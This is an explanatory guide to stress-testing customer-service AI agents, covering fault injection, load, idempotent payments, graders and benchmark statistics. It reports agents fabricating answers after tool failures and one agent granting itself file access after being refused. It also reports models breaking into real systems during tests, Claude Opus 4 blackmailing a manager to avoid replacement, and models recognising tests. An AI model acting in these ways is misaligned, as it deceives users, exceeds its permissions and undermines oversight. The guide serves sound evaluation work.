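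Training can reduce the problem. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer split requests as they would answer complete ones, and the models reached 92 to 100% of their single-message scores. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found an extra difficulty for agents that search documents: splitting a question also changes what the search returns.

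Real conversations contain follow-up questions as well as missing details. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions, and GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Gholami, King and Flanigan gave nine tool-using agents a vague request followed by two more requests. All nine did worse on both follow-ups than on the first request. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of them, scored 74.7% on the first request, 65.4% on the second and 68.6% on the third.

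These two results are weaker evidence about length than the results from split instructions, because a follow-up is a different task and may be harder. In ToolTurns, the judge also saw only the tool results for the current request, so it may have marked agents as failing when they correctly reused earlier results. Opus 4.8 completed 69.6% of all requests but only 39.8% of whole conversations. A drop is expected even if length has no effect, since three independent requests, each with a 69.6% chance of success, would all succeed only 34% of the time. The actual rate was higher because failures were somewhat concentrated in the same conversations.

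The refund shop can test length in three separate ways:

1. Spread the same facts over one, three, six and twelve messages.
2. Give all the facts at once, but have the customer ask about opening hours and delivery charges before returning to the refund.
3. Keep the conversation friendly for two, eight or fifteen turns, then have the customer ask for another person's order details.

The first two should end in the same refund as the short version. In the third, the agent should still refuse, however long the conversation has been.

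### Longer tasks

A task can also be long because it has many steps. If an agent gets each refund right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it will complete 20 refunds without a mistake in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰). A measured result below this figure suggests that the agent gets worse as the task goes on, or that early errors cause later ones.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested long tasks without writing an answer key. They paired each edit with its reverse, such as splitting an accounts file by type of expense and then merging it again. A perfect model would return the original file, so this is another metamorphic relation. They chained ten such pairs and started a fresh session for each edit, so mistakes could build up only in the documents.

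After 20 edits, the three leading models of early 2026 had lost or damaged about 25% of the content on average. Most of the damage came from occasional large errors rather than a steady trickle of small ones. A short test was also a poor guide to a long one:

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |

Other stresses had a larger effect as the task got longer. Removing irrelevant files improved GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two edits and by 6.3 points after 20, so a short test can miss most of the effect of distraction.

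Performance may fall suddenly as tasks get longer, so testers should increase the length in small steps. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened tasks in which an agent acts through a body, such as a robot's. The success rate of GPT-5 variants fell from 93% at the shortest of four lengths to 41%, 26% and 7%. The decline in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) was gentler, with ten models averaging 76.3% on short tasks and 52.1% on very long ones. But tasks that involved extracting structured information hardly got harder for the models, even when people would have needed more time. Testers should therefore measure length by what the agent has to do, such as the number of tool calls or items, rather than by the time a person would take.

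An ordinary refund takes three or four tool calls, so this matters little to the shop at first. It will matter if a customer returns eight items from three orders, or if the shop lets the agent work through a whole day's returns by itself.

### Many customers at once

More customers don't normally make a model's answers worse, but they can slow down the systems around it. The number of open chats equals the number that start per minute multiplied by their average length in minutes. If two customers start a chat with a shop's agent every minute and each chat lasts ten minutes, 20 chats are open at once. If slow replies stretch the chats to 15 minutes, that rises to 30, even though customers arrive at the same rate.

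Companies that supply models also set rate limits, which cap how many calls a customer may make in a given time. If a refund chat needs 12 model calls, two new chats per minute produce 24 calls per minute. A limit of 30 calls per minute leaves only six, half of what another chat needs. If the agent immediately retries refused calls, the retries can use up those remaining calls.

The shop should test load on a copy of the system, using invented customers and the same tasks as in the baseline. It can start with the traffic of a normal hour, then try that of the busiest hour of the past year, and then double that. In a separate test with few customers, it can delay each tool's answer by 1, 5, 20 and 60 seconds to isolate the effect of waiting. Some simulated customers should write "hello?" during the wait or open a second chat. If the agent checks in both chats before either refund for the kettle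 has been made, it may pay twice, which tests that run one conversation at a time would not reveal.

Among these studies, only Gupta's deliberately varies anything close to load. In its additional runs, agents succeeded in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts and in 75 of 80 with rate-limit errors. Gupta noticed that agents sometimes gave up after a rate-limit error instead of trying again. The difference of four runs is too small to show which problem is worse. The errors were also artificial and occurred in single conversations, rather than being caused by many people using the agent at once.

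Researchers usually try to keep load from affecting benchmark results. Xu and colleagues allowed three attempts after a rate limit or timeout, with waits that started at 30 seconds and grew. That is reasonable for comparing models, but a customer would wait half a minute or more without a reply. The shop should set a maximum waiting time and count a correct refund that arrives too late as a failure.

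At each level of load, the tester should record:

- correct outcomes and duplicate payments
- the median response time, and the time that the slowest 5% of replies exceed
- refused calls and repeated attempts
- chats that the customer abandoned or the agent handed to staff
- the cost per settled case

The tester should keep recording after the load returns to normal. Unanswered messages and repeated calls can pile up during a busy hour, and the shop needs to know how long the next customers will wait.

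## Stress tests that make the agent's tools fail

Tools fail under heavy load, but also because of expired passwords, faulty updates and broken connections. Testers can't wait for these to happen, so they make a tool or message fail on purpose and watch how the agent responds. This is called fault injection, and engineers have long used it to test processors, networks and online services. Agents add the danger that a failure goes unnoticed. When a payment call fails, an ordinary program usually stops or shows an error, but an agent may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

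### Choosing what fails, for how long and where

The same tool can fail in several ways:

| Fault | What the refund agent receives |
|---|---|
| Error message | "Payment service unavailable" |
| Delay | The correct reply, 30 seconds late |
| Silence | Nothing |
| Wrong but plausible value | A delivery date ten days later than the true one |
| Missing data | Two of the order's four items |
| Changed format | The amount under a new field name |
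| False success | "Refund paid", although no money has moved |

A fault can happen once, come and go, or last until somebody repairs it. The tester needs to decide first which kind to simulate, because the correct outcome depends on it. If the lookup tool fails once, the customer should still get 45 dollars after a second attempt. If the payment tool stays broken, the agent should tell the customer and hand the case to staff.

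The tester also chooses where the fault occurs. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a testing tool that can disturb calls to tools, calls to the language model, and messages between agents. A shop with a single agent can start by disturbing calls to the agent's four tools, one tool at a time.

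### Where the injector sits

The injector is usually a small program between the agent and its tools. The agent connects to it as if it were the tool, and the program passes the calls on. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) presents MCP-Injector, which works this way for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It forwards, delays, blocks or alters each exchange and logs what it did, without requiring changes to the agent or the tools.

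For a tool that moves money, it matters whether the fault occurs before or after the payment. The injector can block the request so that no money moves, or it can drop the reply after the tool has paid out 45 dollars. The agent gets no reply in either case. MCP-Injector creates errors and missing replies without contacting the real tool, so a shop would have to add a test in which the payment succeeds but the reply is lost.

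The injector needs testing too. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task through an injector that changed nothing and found no significant difference from a direct connection. For every task in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) used a program to check that normal runs contained no faults, that each fault occurred exactly once, and that a corrupted reply left the underlying data intact.

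Even a working fault injector has no effect if the agent never calls the targeted tool. Kraishan's "missing tool" fault occurred in only 71% of the runs planned for it. Kraishan left out the other runs because counting them would have made the agents look more robust than they were.

### A fault mix taken from real reports

Iannillo and colleagues wanted the faults in their tests to resemble those that developers report. They collected discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 public repositories of MCP software, and used GPT-4o to sort 57,240 of them by what had failed and for how long. Most described no failure, so they based the final mix of faults on 13,824 reports. Two researchers also labeled 117 discussions by hand, with high agreement (kappa was 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for its duration).

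Error messages made up 71% of the faults, wrong or malformed content 19%, and delays and silences 10%. About 91% of the faults were permanent. That share is probably higher than in everyday service, because people report bugs they can reproduce and rarely write up a ten-second outage. The researchers therefore call this mix of faults a stress profile and don't use it to estimate how often tools fail.

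The researchers tested two of OpenAI's open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three agent frameworks, or scaffolds. Each combination attempted 25 tasks three times under each of three conditions: a direct connection, an inactive injector and an active one. A language model graded the results of the 1,350 runs from 0 to 10.

With the injector active, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23. Between 88% and 97% of runs still finished, depending on the model and framework, so a company that only watched for crashes would have noticed little. Some runs finished without any tools, including one in which the agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A refund agent that skipped its tools would report a payment it hadn't made.

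In most runs the injector picked one permanent fault at the first tool call and applied it to every tool from then on, so the agent had no other route to try. One agent told the user that a map search was unavailable and offered a different approach, but it still scored 0 on every measure. The fall to 3.23 therefore shows how much useful work is lost when every tool fails, but it is a poor measure of how sensibly the agents reacted.

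When tools failed, the larger model kept no greater share of its normal score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). This is weak evidence that size doesn't help, because the 95% interval for the difference was wide (−0.39 to 0.37, where 1 is the whole normal score) and the two models scored almost the same without faults (8.37 and 8.13). The choice of framework may matter more. Agents in LangChain lost about 4.3 points, and those in the other two frameworks lost 0.8 to 0.9 points more. But these differences were only borderline significant, and agents in one of the other frameworks made far more tool calls and so encountered more faults.

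After a failed call, the agents switched to a different tool 57% of the time, retried the same tool 21% of the time, and otherwise answered without further calls. The researchers could read the larger model's reasoning in one framework. In the traces they examined, the model never determined whether a fault was temporary or permanent. It tended to treat the fault as its own input error and retry with a small change. In one run, the agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row.

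### Why an earlier study found tool faults almost harmless

Rabanser and colleagues saw little effect from tool faults, but automatic retries kept most of the faults from reaching the agent. Their injector picked one call in five for a fault, then retried it up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. A fault reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which happens in 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls per run would encounter no faults in about 81% of its runs.

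| | Rabanser and colleagues | Iannillo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that reach the agent | About 2% of calls, independently | Usually every call from the first |
| Result | Pass or fail | Score from 0 to 10 |
| Models | 15 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Two open-weight models from OpenAI |

A graded score also falls when an agent finishes with a poorer answer, which a pass-or-fail test may miss. Nobody has tested these differences separately, but the difference in how many faults reached the agents is so large that it could explain most of the contrast. A shop should test its agent with both a brief network problem and a payment service that is down all afternoon, since they call for different responses.

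Kraishan's faults were mild in another way, as each occurred once and later calls worked normally. Two fault-free runs by the same model ended in the same state 63.3% of the time, and a run with a timeout matched a fault-free run 59.6% of the time. Without the second fault-free run, Kraishan would have blamed the timeouts for ordinary variation. The only fault that clearly made things worse was a report that a tool no longer existed, which lowered the match rate to 39.9%.

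### Faults that the agent doesn't notice

An agent can respond to a fault only if it detects the fault. Kraishan tested six models on 24 tasks and used a language model to judge whether the agent had treated a result as a problem, based on its next message. The agents did so in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error message, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of cases where the call had succeeded, so some of the apparent detections may have been luck. Telling two of the models to check every result made no measurable difference.

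In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined what agents tell the user after a tool fails. They ran four models on 30 tasks with nine kinds of fault, for a total of 2,100 runs. Depending on the model, 19% to 68% of runs ended with the correct result, and 6% to 26% ended with a confident false answer. In one run, a tool returned only half of a sales table, and the agent added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000. The true figure was $48,750.

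Agents gave false answers most often when the tool returned incomplete data, in 38.3% of runs. That is probably an underestimate, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's reply contained nothing that the injector could cut. When the tool refused access, agents gave false answers in 15.3% of runs and mostly admitted that they had no result. To confirm the effect, the researchers kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only the reply. Agents then gave false answers in 35.2% of runs with incomplete data, 19.8% with an empty reply and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

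Agents that repeated a failing call three or more times gave false answers in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. When a tool returned incomplete or malformed data, agents usually accepted the first reply and carried on. Telling them never to invent a value lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't help when data was missing, because the agents hadn't realized that anything was wrong. The refund shop could have its lookup tool also return the number of items in the order, so that a program can detect a list that is too short.

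A fair test must also give the agent a way to discover the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into τ-bench's shop and airline. In one, the tool confirms a change to a reservation without making it, which the agent can discover by looking up the reservation again. In 44 runs across all the faults, an agent relied on false information and evidence against that information also appeared. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27.

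An agent that overlooks evidence it already has needs better reasoning, and one that looks too late needs a rule that makes it check before confirming anything. If the refund shop's lookup tool doesn't show whether a refund has gone through, the agent can't detect a false "refund paid", so the shop should fix the tool first.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose the payment service sends 45 dollars to the customer's card, but its reply to the agent gets lost. If the agent tries again, the customer receives 90 dollars. If it assumes the payment failed, it tells the customer something false, and an employee may pay again later. If it assumes the payment succeeded, it is right this time, but it would be wrong whenever the request itself got lost.

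The usual protection is idempotency, meaning that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. The shop gives every refund a unique number and sends it with each attempt, and the payment service pays only once per number. If the control software creates a new number for each attempt, the service can pay the same refund twice. If the software builds the number from only the order and the amount, the service will block a legitimate second refund for another 45-dollar kettle in the same order.

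Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested whether this protection is enough. The actions were alerts, support tickets and changes to a case's status rather than payments, but a lost reply creates the same uncertainty. Xu recorded 96 model responses in advance and replayed them through several versions of the control software, interrupting it at chosen points. The experiment therefore tests the software around the model and can't show whether a model would choose to retry. A separate log at the receiving system counted what had really happened. When the reply was lost or late, the results on Linux were:

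| Control software | Repeated actions | Outcome left unknown |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against repeats | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Protection, but no check afterwards | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Protection and a check afterwards | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The second version avoids paying anyone twice, but the shop still doesn't know whether the customer has been paid. The third version checks with the receiving system whether the payment went through, a step called reconciliation, and then completes the task.

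The figure of 66 depends on the mix of actions. Without protection, every alert and ticket update happened twice, but no status change did, because the receiving system rejected changes to a case that had already moved on. An unprotected payment tool would behave like the alerts and pay on every attempt.

With full protection, the software ran at about a seventh of the speed of the simplest version. Even so, the slower of Xu's two computers managed three actions per second, far more than a shop with two new chats per minute needs. A more serious drawback was that when the software couldn't save evidence of what it had done, it left 75 of 100 actions unfinished rather than complete them without a record. A shop has to decide whether it wants this behaviour and who will deal with the unfinished refunds.

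To test its own agent, the shop can interrupt the refund before the agent sends the request, after the payment but before the reply, and after the reply but before the agent records it. It should also delay one reply until after the agent has tried again. If the payment service recovers, the records should show exactly one payment of 45 dollars in every case.

### Faults in messages between agents

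Some systems divide the work between several agents. In a larger shop, one agent might talk to the customer and send a second agent the instruction "refund the kettle, but not the toaster". If the message loses its last four words, the second agent still receives a readable instruction.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested systems of cooperating agents by making messages disappear, arrive late, lose content, or carry outdated or altered information. They used 100 tasks, three models and three layouts. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed. Among the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when messages had lost part of their content.

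The failure rate is partly due to the grading, because on some tasks a run could fail with a correct answer if the delivered evidence didn't support it. The way the agents were connected mattered even more. Among runs with faults, 3.3% succeeded in a simple chain of agents and 3.2% succeeded with a supervising agent. In a third layout, which also sent the evidence directly to the agent that made the decision, 53.0% succeeded.

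But the researchers' second route carried a copy made before the fault. It raised success by about 66 percentage points when evidence was lost in the final handover, but by less than one point when an earlier fault affected both routes. In a smaller experiment, none of 18 runs succeeded once the same fault reached every route. A backup is therefore worth having if it doesn't depend on the part that failed. Changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the second route fixed 19.3% to 27.0%.

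Different faults also need different protection. In one test, resending lost messages and blocking duplicates rescued 67.9% of the 106 failed runs. Checking the evidence and fetching it again if it was incomplete rescued the remaining 32.1% and none of the first group. In the larger shop, the paying agent should use both protections, and compare the item and amount with the order before it pays.

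Delays can spread as well. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed one message by a second in ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Runs took 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was only about 7 seconds, so a few very long runs account for most of the average increase. Run times also vary without any fault, so chance may explain part of the increase.

### What the agent should do when a tool fails

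Kaynar and colleagues wrote a short guide to recovery for a second model that supervised the agent. It recommends one or two retries for temporary faults, no retries after a refusal, and an honest report when nothing works. For a tool that only reads data, this is sensible. For a payment tool, an automatic retry after a timeout is how customers get paid twice, so the refund shop needs two columns:

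| Fault | Lookup tool | Payment tool |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or brief outage | Retry once or twice, then use another permitted source | Check whether the payment went through, then retry with the same refund number |
| Access refused | Don't retry; hand over to staff | Don't retry; hand over to staff |
| Incomplete or garbled reply | Fetch it once more, then treat it as unavailable | Check the payment record before telling the customer anything |
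| Nothing works | Explain what is unavailable and hand over | Stop, promise nothing and hand over |

Working around a failed tool is good behavior only if the agent is allowed to use the workaround. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' experiments, agents could change the permissions of a file they weren't allowed to read, and DeepSeek-V4's correct results rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The benchmark counts this as recovery, but a refund agent that gives itself access after being refused has created a security incident.

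The supervising model, together with automatic checks of the final answer, raised correct results from 45.6% to 56.3% and lowered false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Much of the checking was simple code that tested whether the figures in the answer appeared in the tools' output. This did little against incomplete data, because figures taken from a partial reply still appear in the output. A refund agent allows a stronger check, because a program can hold back any message announcing a refund until the payment record contains a matching entry.

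Clear error messages help too, and the shop has to write them itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) surveyed software that runs language models or relays calls to them, and found none that rewrites or annotates a failed tool result. The model receives whatever the shop's control software sends. A message such as "No money has moved, and you can safely retry" is more useful to it than "Error 500".

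### Keeping the test away from real systems

An agent that loses its usual tool may look for another way to finish the job, so a fault test can lead it to systems it never touches in normal runs. Testers therefore have to isolate everything the agent could reach, not only the tools on its list.

Kaynar and colleagues gave each run a new folder with its own small database, and a local web server that returned prepared replies. They also limited the agent to 24 commands. That limit alone doesn't block network access, because the allowed commands included Python, and a Python program can open a network connection unless something else prevents it.

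Telling an agent that it is in a simulation doesn't isolate it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

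Before it makes anything fail, the refund shop should:

1. Run a copy of the agent on a separate network that blocks every outgoing connection except the few that the test needs, such as the one to the model's supplier.
2. Use invented customers, dummy cards and email addresses that can't belong to anyone, with passwords that the real payment service rejects.
3. Have a program inside the test network try to reach the real payment service, the real customer database and a public website. If any attempt succeeds, the test doesn't start.
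4. Set a limit on the number of payments and keep a switch that stops all runs at once.
5. Search the real payment and email records afterwards for anything that came from the test.

The third step takes seconds, so the shop can repeat it before every session in case a setting has changed.

### Agents that suspect a test

Agents can often tell a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5, while people scored 0.92. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats.

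An agent can behave very differently in runs where it suspects a test. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented company where it could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote and didn't control what it believed, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. In the security incidents of 2026, by contrast, models that treated real systems as simulated did more harm.

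Neither 2025 study involved broken tools, so it is unclear how suspicion would affect a refund agent whose payment call fails. The tester can at least remove obvious clues that it is a test, such as a customer called "Test Test", an order for 99,999 dollars or four tools that all break in the same second. MCP-Injector attaches a label to altered replies so that logging software can recognize them, and the shop should make sure that the model never sees this label.

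Copying faults from the shop's own logs and scattering them among normal runs also helps. The tester can then search the traces for runs in which the agent mentions a test or simulation and compare them with the rest, although an agent may suspect a test without mentioning it. If the agent, once in service, handles real outages less carefully than injected ones, the shop has reason to doubt its test results.

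## Grading the runs and deciding how many to make

Once the shop has recorded its boundary and stress tests, it has to decide which runs passed. The grader makes mistakes, and chance affects every percentage from a limited number of runs. Either problem can hide the differences the shop is looking for.

### What each kind of grader misses

A program that checks the final state costs little to run and gives the same result every time. In the kettle example, it compares the payment record with the expected refund of 45 dollars. But it can't detect anything that leaves no record, so an agent that tells a caller a stranger's address and then pays the right refund will pass.

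The program also can't tell a proper refusal from no work at all. On day 31 no money should move, so an agent that crashes on the first message would pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some tasks ask for things the policy forbids. In the benchmark's second version, *Veritas* (2026) counted 24 airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing in the database. For refusals, the refund shop's program should also require that the agent looked up the order and gave the customer a reason.

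A state check can also mark good runs as failures unless its answer key includes every acceptable final state. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flight booking for which τ-bench accepted only zero checked bags, although three free bags were just as valid.

A language model that reads the whole trace can catch the leaked address. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, used one to find out how often agents gave in to airline customers who pressed for an exception. It followed a fixed series of questions:

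1. Which rule applies?
2. Did the customer ask for something the rule forbids, and push for it?
3. Did the agent's actions break the rule?
4. Did the agent break it to satisfy that request?

GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two always solved about the same share of tasks. The grading model needs the agent's instructions and the tools' replies as well as the messages, or it has to guess what the rule was.

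Human graders notice problems that no grading question covers, but they are slow. They can start with the steps that change a record, which made up 14 to 18% of steps in Cuadron and colleagues' traces. Runs with too many or too few of these steps failed far more often than runs with too many or too few lookups, partly because τ-bench grades the state of the database, which lookups don't change.

These methods can be combined. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) keeps τ-bench's test of success, counts the required actions that the agent left out, and uses GPT-5 to judge whatever needs interpretation. The refund shop could use a program to check the money, a model to read the traces for leaks and skipped checks, and a person to review what the model flags.

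### Faulty tasks in τ-bench

All three kinds of grader depend on the task being sound. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed τ-bench and found answer keys that broke the benchmark's own policy. In one airline task, the key included a 150-dollar certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent that followed the policy failed the task.

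They also judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions too vague. For example, a simulated customer with two credit cards on file would ask to pay with "the credit card", and the grader accepted only one of them. They estimated that inconsistencies of all kinds limited scores to roughly 70% for the airline and 92% for the shop.

After they had corrected the tasks and clarified the instructions, the order of the models changed:

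| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first in the ranking. The original differences between models were small enough to be due to chance, so the old ranking meant little. The clearer instructions removed mistakes, but they may also have made some tasks easier.

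Rabanser and colleagues instead dropped the 24 airline tasks in which this review had found errors, which left the 26 in their study. Princeton University publishes results for 13 agents on all 50 tasks on a page called *Benchmark*, and results for 13 agents on the 26 sound tasks on another page called *Benchmark*. The averages are:

| Measure | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 44% | 62% |
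| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Robustness | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Calibration improved because wrong answer keys no longer made correct agents look overconfident. Consistency stayed the same on average, since an agent that always fails a task counts as consistent.

The choice of 26 tasks is open to dispute. Kirgis and colleagues also reviewed the tasks and found 25 faulty: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Only 20 of these were among the 24 that Cuadron and colleagues had found faulty, so the other five were among the 26 tasks judged sound.

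When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 tasks they judged faulty, the average share of tasks that an agent solved in all five runs rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They conclude that the benchmark had understated the agents' ability by about half. However, they began by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed, and their automated reviewers examined only failed runs. This method finds answer keys that reject good runs, and correcting those raises scores, but it misses graders that accept bad runs, such as the empty responses that passed 38% of tasks.

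Sierra says many of the corrections in the benchmark's third version came from outside reviews, especially Amazon's. Because of the corrections, scores from different versions are not comparable.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues wanted a general way to find such faults. They studied 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems, and turned the lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has one part on reporting and two on validity:

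- Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure.
- Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated correct results by 31 percentage points because its test inputs missed many errors. The researchers also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, which reduced its overestimate by 33 points.

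Several of the checks suit a shop's own tests. The shop should restore the database before each run, so that one test's refund doesn't affect the next. It should run a scripted correct solution for each task to prove that the task is solvable. It should investigate surprising results, since repeated failure on an easy task may mean the task is impossible.

Another check is whether the agent has access to the answers. Princeton removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

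### Checking a grader against human labels

To build a model-based grader, Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading some traces, and narrowing the question to conditions that settle each case. People should then label traces that nobody used while refining the instructions, including similar numbers of violations and good runs. Comparing the two sets of verdicts gives three figures:

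- The catch rate, or recall, is the share of real violations that the grader flags.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good runs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are real violations.

Their review of τ-bench is an example, although they were judging whether tasks were faulty, not whether an agent had broken a rule. The table treats their list of 25 faulty tasks as the correct answer. Kappa, calculated from their counts, measures agreement beyond chance.

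| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuadron and colleagues | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.44 |

The models found nearly all the faulty tasks but also flagged many sound ones. Their recall may be overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues checked the tasks by hand after seeing the models' first list. The two human reviews differed on nine of the 50 tasks, so human labels aren't a perfect standard. The refund shop should have two people label the same traces independently and settle their disagreements before judging the grader.

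Which grading errors are acceptable depends on the purpose. If the shop is looking for leaks of personal data, it should choose a grader that misses as few leaks as possible, since a person can quickly dismiss a handful of false alarms. If it wants to know how often something happens, misses and false alarms both matter.

### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the labels show that the shop's grader catches 83% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of good runs. In the full test, it flags 8% of all runs. If r is the true rate of violations, the flags consist of caught violations and false alarms:

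0.08 = 0.83 × r + 0.05 × (1 − r)

r = (0.08 − 0.05) ÷ (0.83 − 0.05) = 0.038

The true rate is about 3.8%, less than half the rate the grader reported. In 1,000 runs, the grader catches 32 of about 38 violations and wrongly flags 48 of the 962 good runs, so only 40% of its flags are real. Lin and colleagues' judge produced mostly false alarms for the same reason.

On a labeled set with equal numbers of violations and good runs, the same grader would have a precision of 94%. Precision depends on how common violations are, so the shop can't assume it will be the same on the full test. The shop can apply the labeled set's catch rate and false-alarm rate to the full test if the labeled traces resemble the others. Stressed runs may be longer and harder to judge, so the shop should label some of those separately.

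The corrected figure is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it. If the 5% comes from five false alarms in 100 good runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%. At 2%, the formula gives a violation rate of 7.4%. Above 8%, it gives a negative number, so false alarms alone could explain all the flags.

A more reliable method is to have a person read all 80 flagged runs, which removes the false alarms and leaves 32 confirmed violations. The person then reads a random sample of the other 920 runs to estimate how many violations the grader missed.

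### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures, pass@k and pass^k, show how an agent's failures are spread over its tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. A benchmark's score on each measure is the average over its tasks.

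The two agents from the outcome consistency example, which share a success rate of 80%, differ greatly here too:

| Agent | Average success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on each of ten tasks | 80% | 99.8% | 41% |
| Always succeeds on eight tasks, never on two | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A high pass@k is useful when something can pick out a correct attempt, as a programmer's tests can. A refund agent gets one attempt per customer, so the shop needs pass^k, which shows whether four customers with the same request would all get the right answer.

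The tester doesn't know p and has to estimate both measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeeded. In the usual estimators, C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a, and is zero if b is larger than a:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Suppose the agent succeeds at the kettle task in four of five runs, and the shop wants to estimate pass^2. There are ten ways to choose two of the five runs, and six of them contain only successes, so the estimate is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the measured rate raises the average of its square. Every pair contains at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1.

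The tester needs at least k runs per task to estimate pass^k. With exactly k runs, a task's estimate is 1 if every run succeeded and 0 otherwise, which is very rough.

### How precise a success rate is

The standard error describes how far a measured rate typically lies from the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for n independent pass-or-fail results with success rate p:

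standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured success rate. If the refund agent succeeds in 90 of 100 independent tasks, the standard error is 3 points and the interval runs from about 84% to 96%. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many tasks.

The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100%. It gives an interval of zero width after 20 successes in 20 runs, and a lower limit below zero for three wrong payments in 20 runs. An exact or Wilson interval, which most statistics software can calculate, avoids both problems.

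The results also have to be independent. If the shop runs ten tasks 30 times each, it has 300 results but has tested only ten tasks. If the agent always succeeds at eight and always fails at two, the shop will learn nothing more about how the agent would handle an eleventh from another thousand runs of the same tasks.

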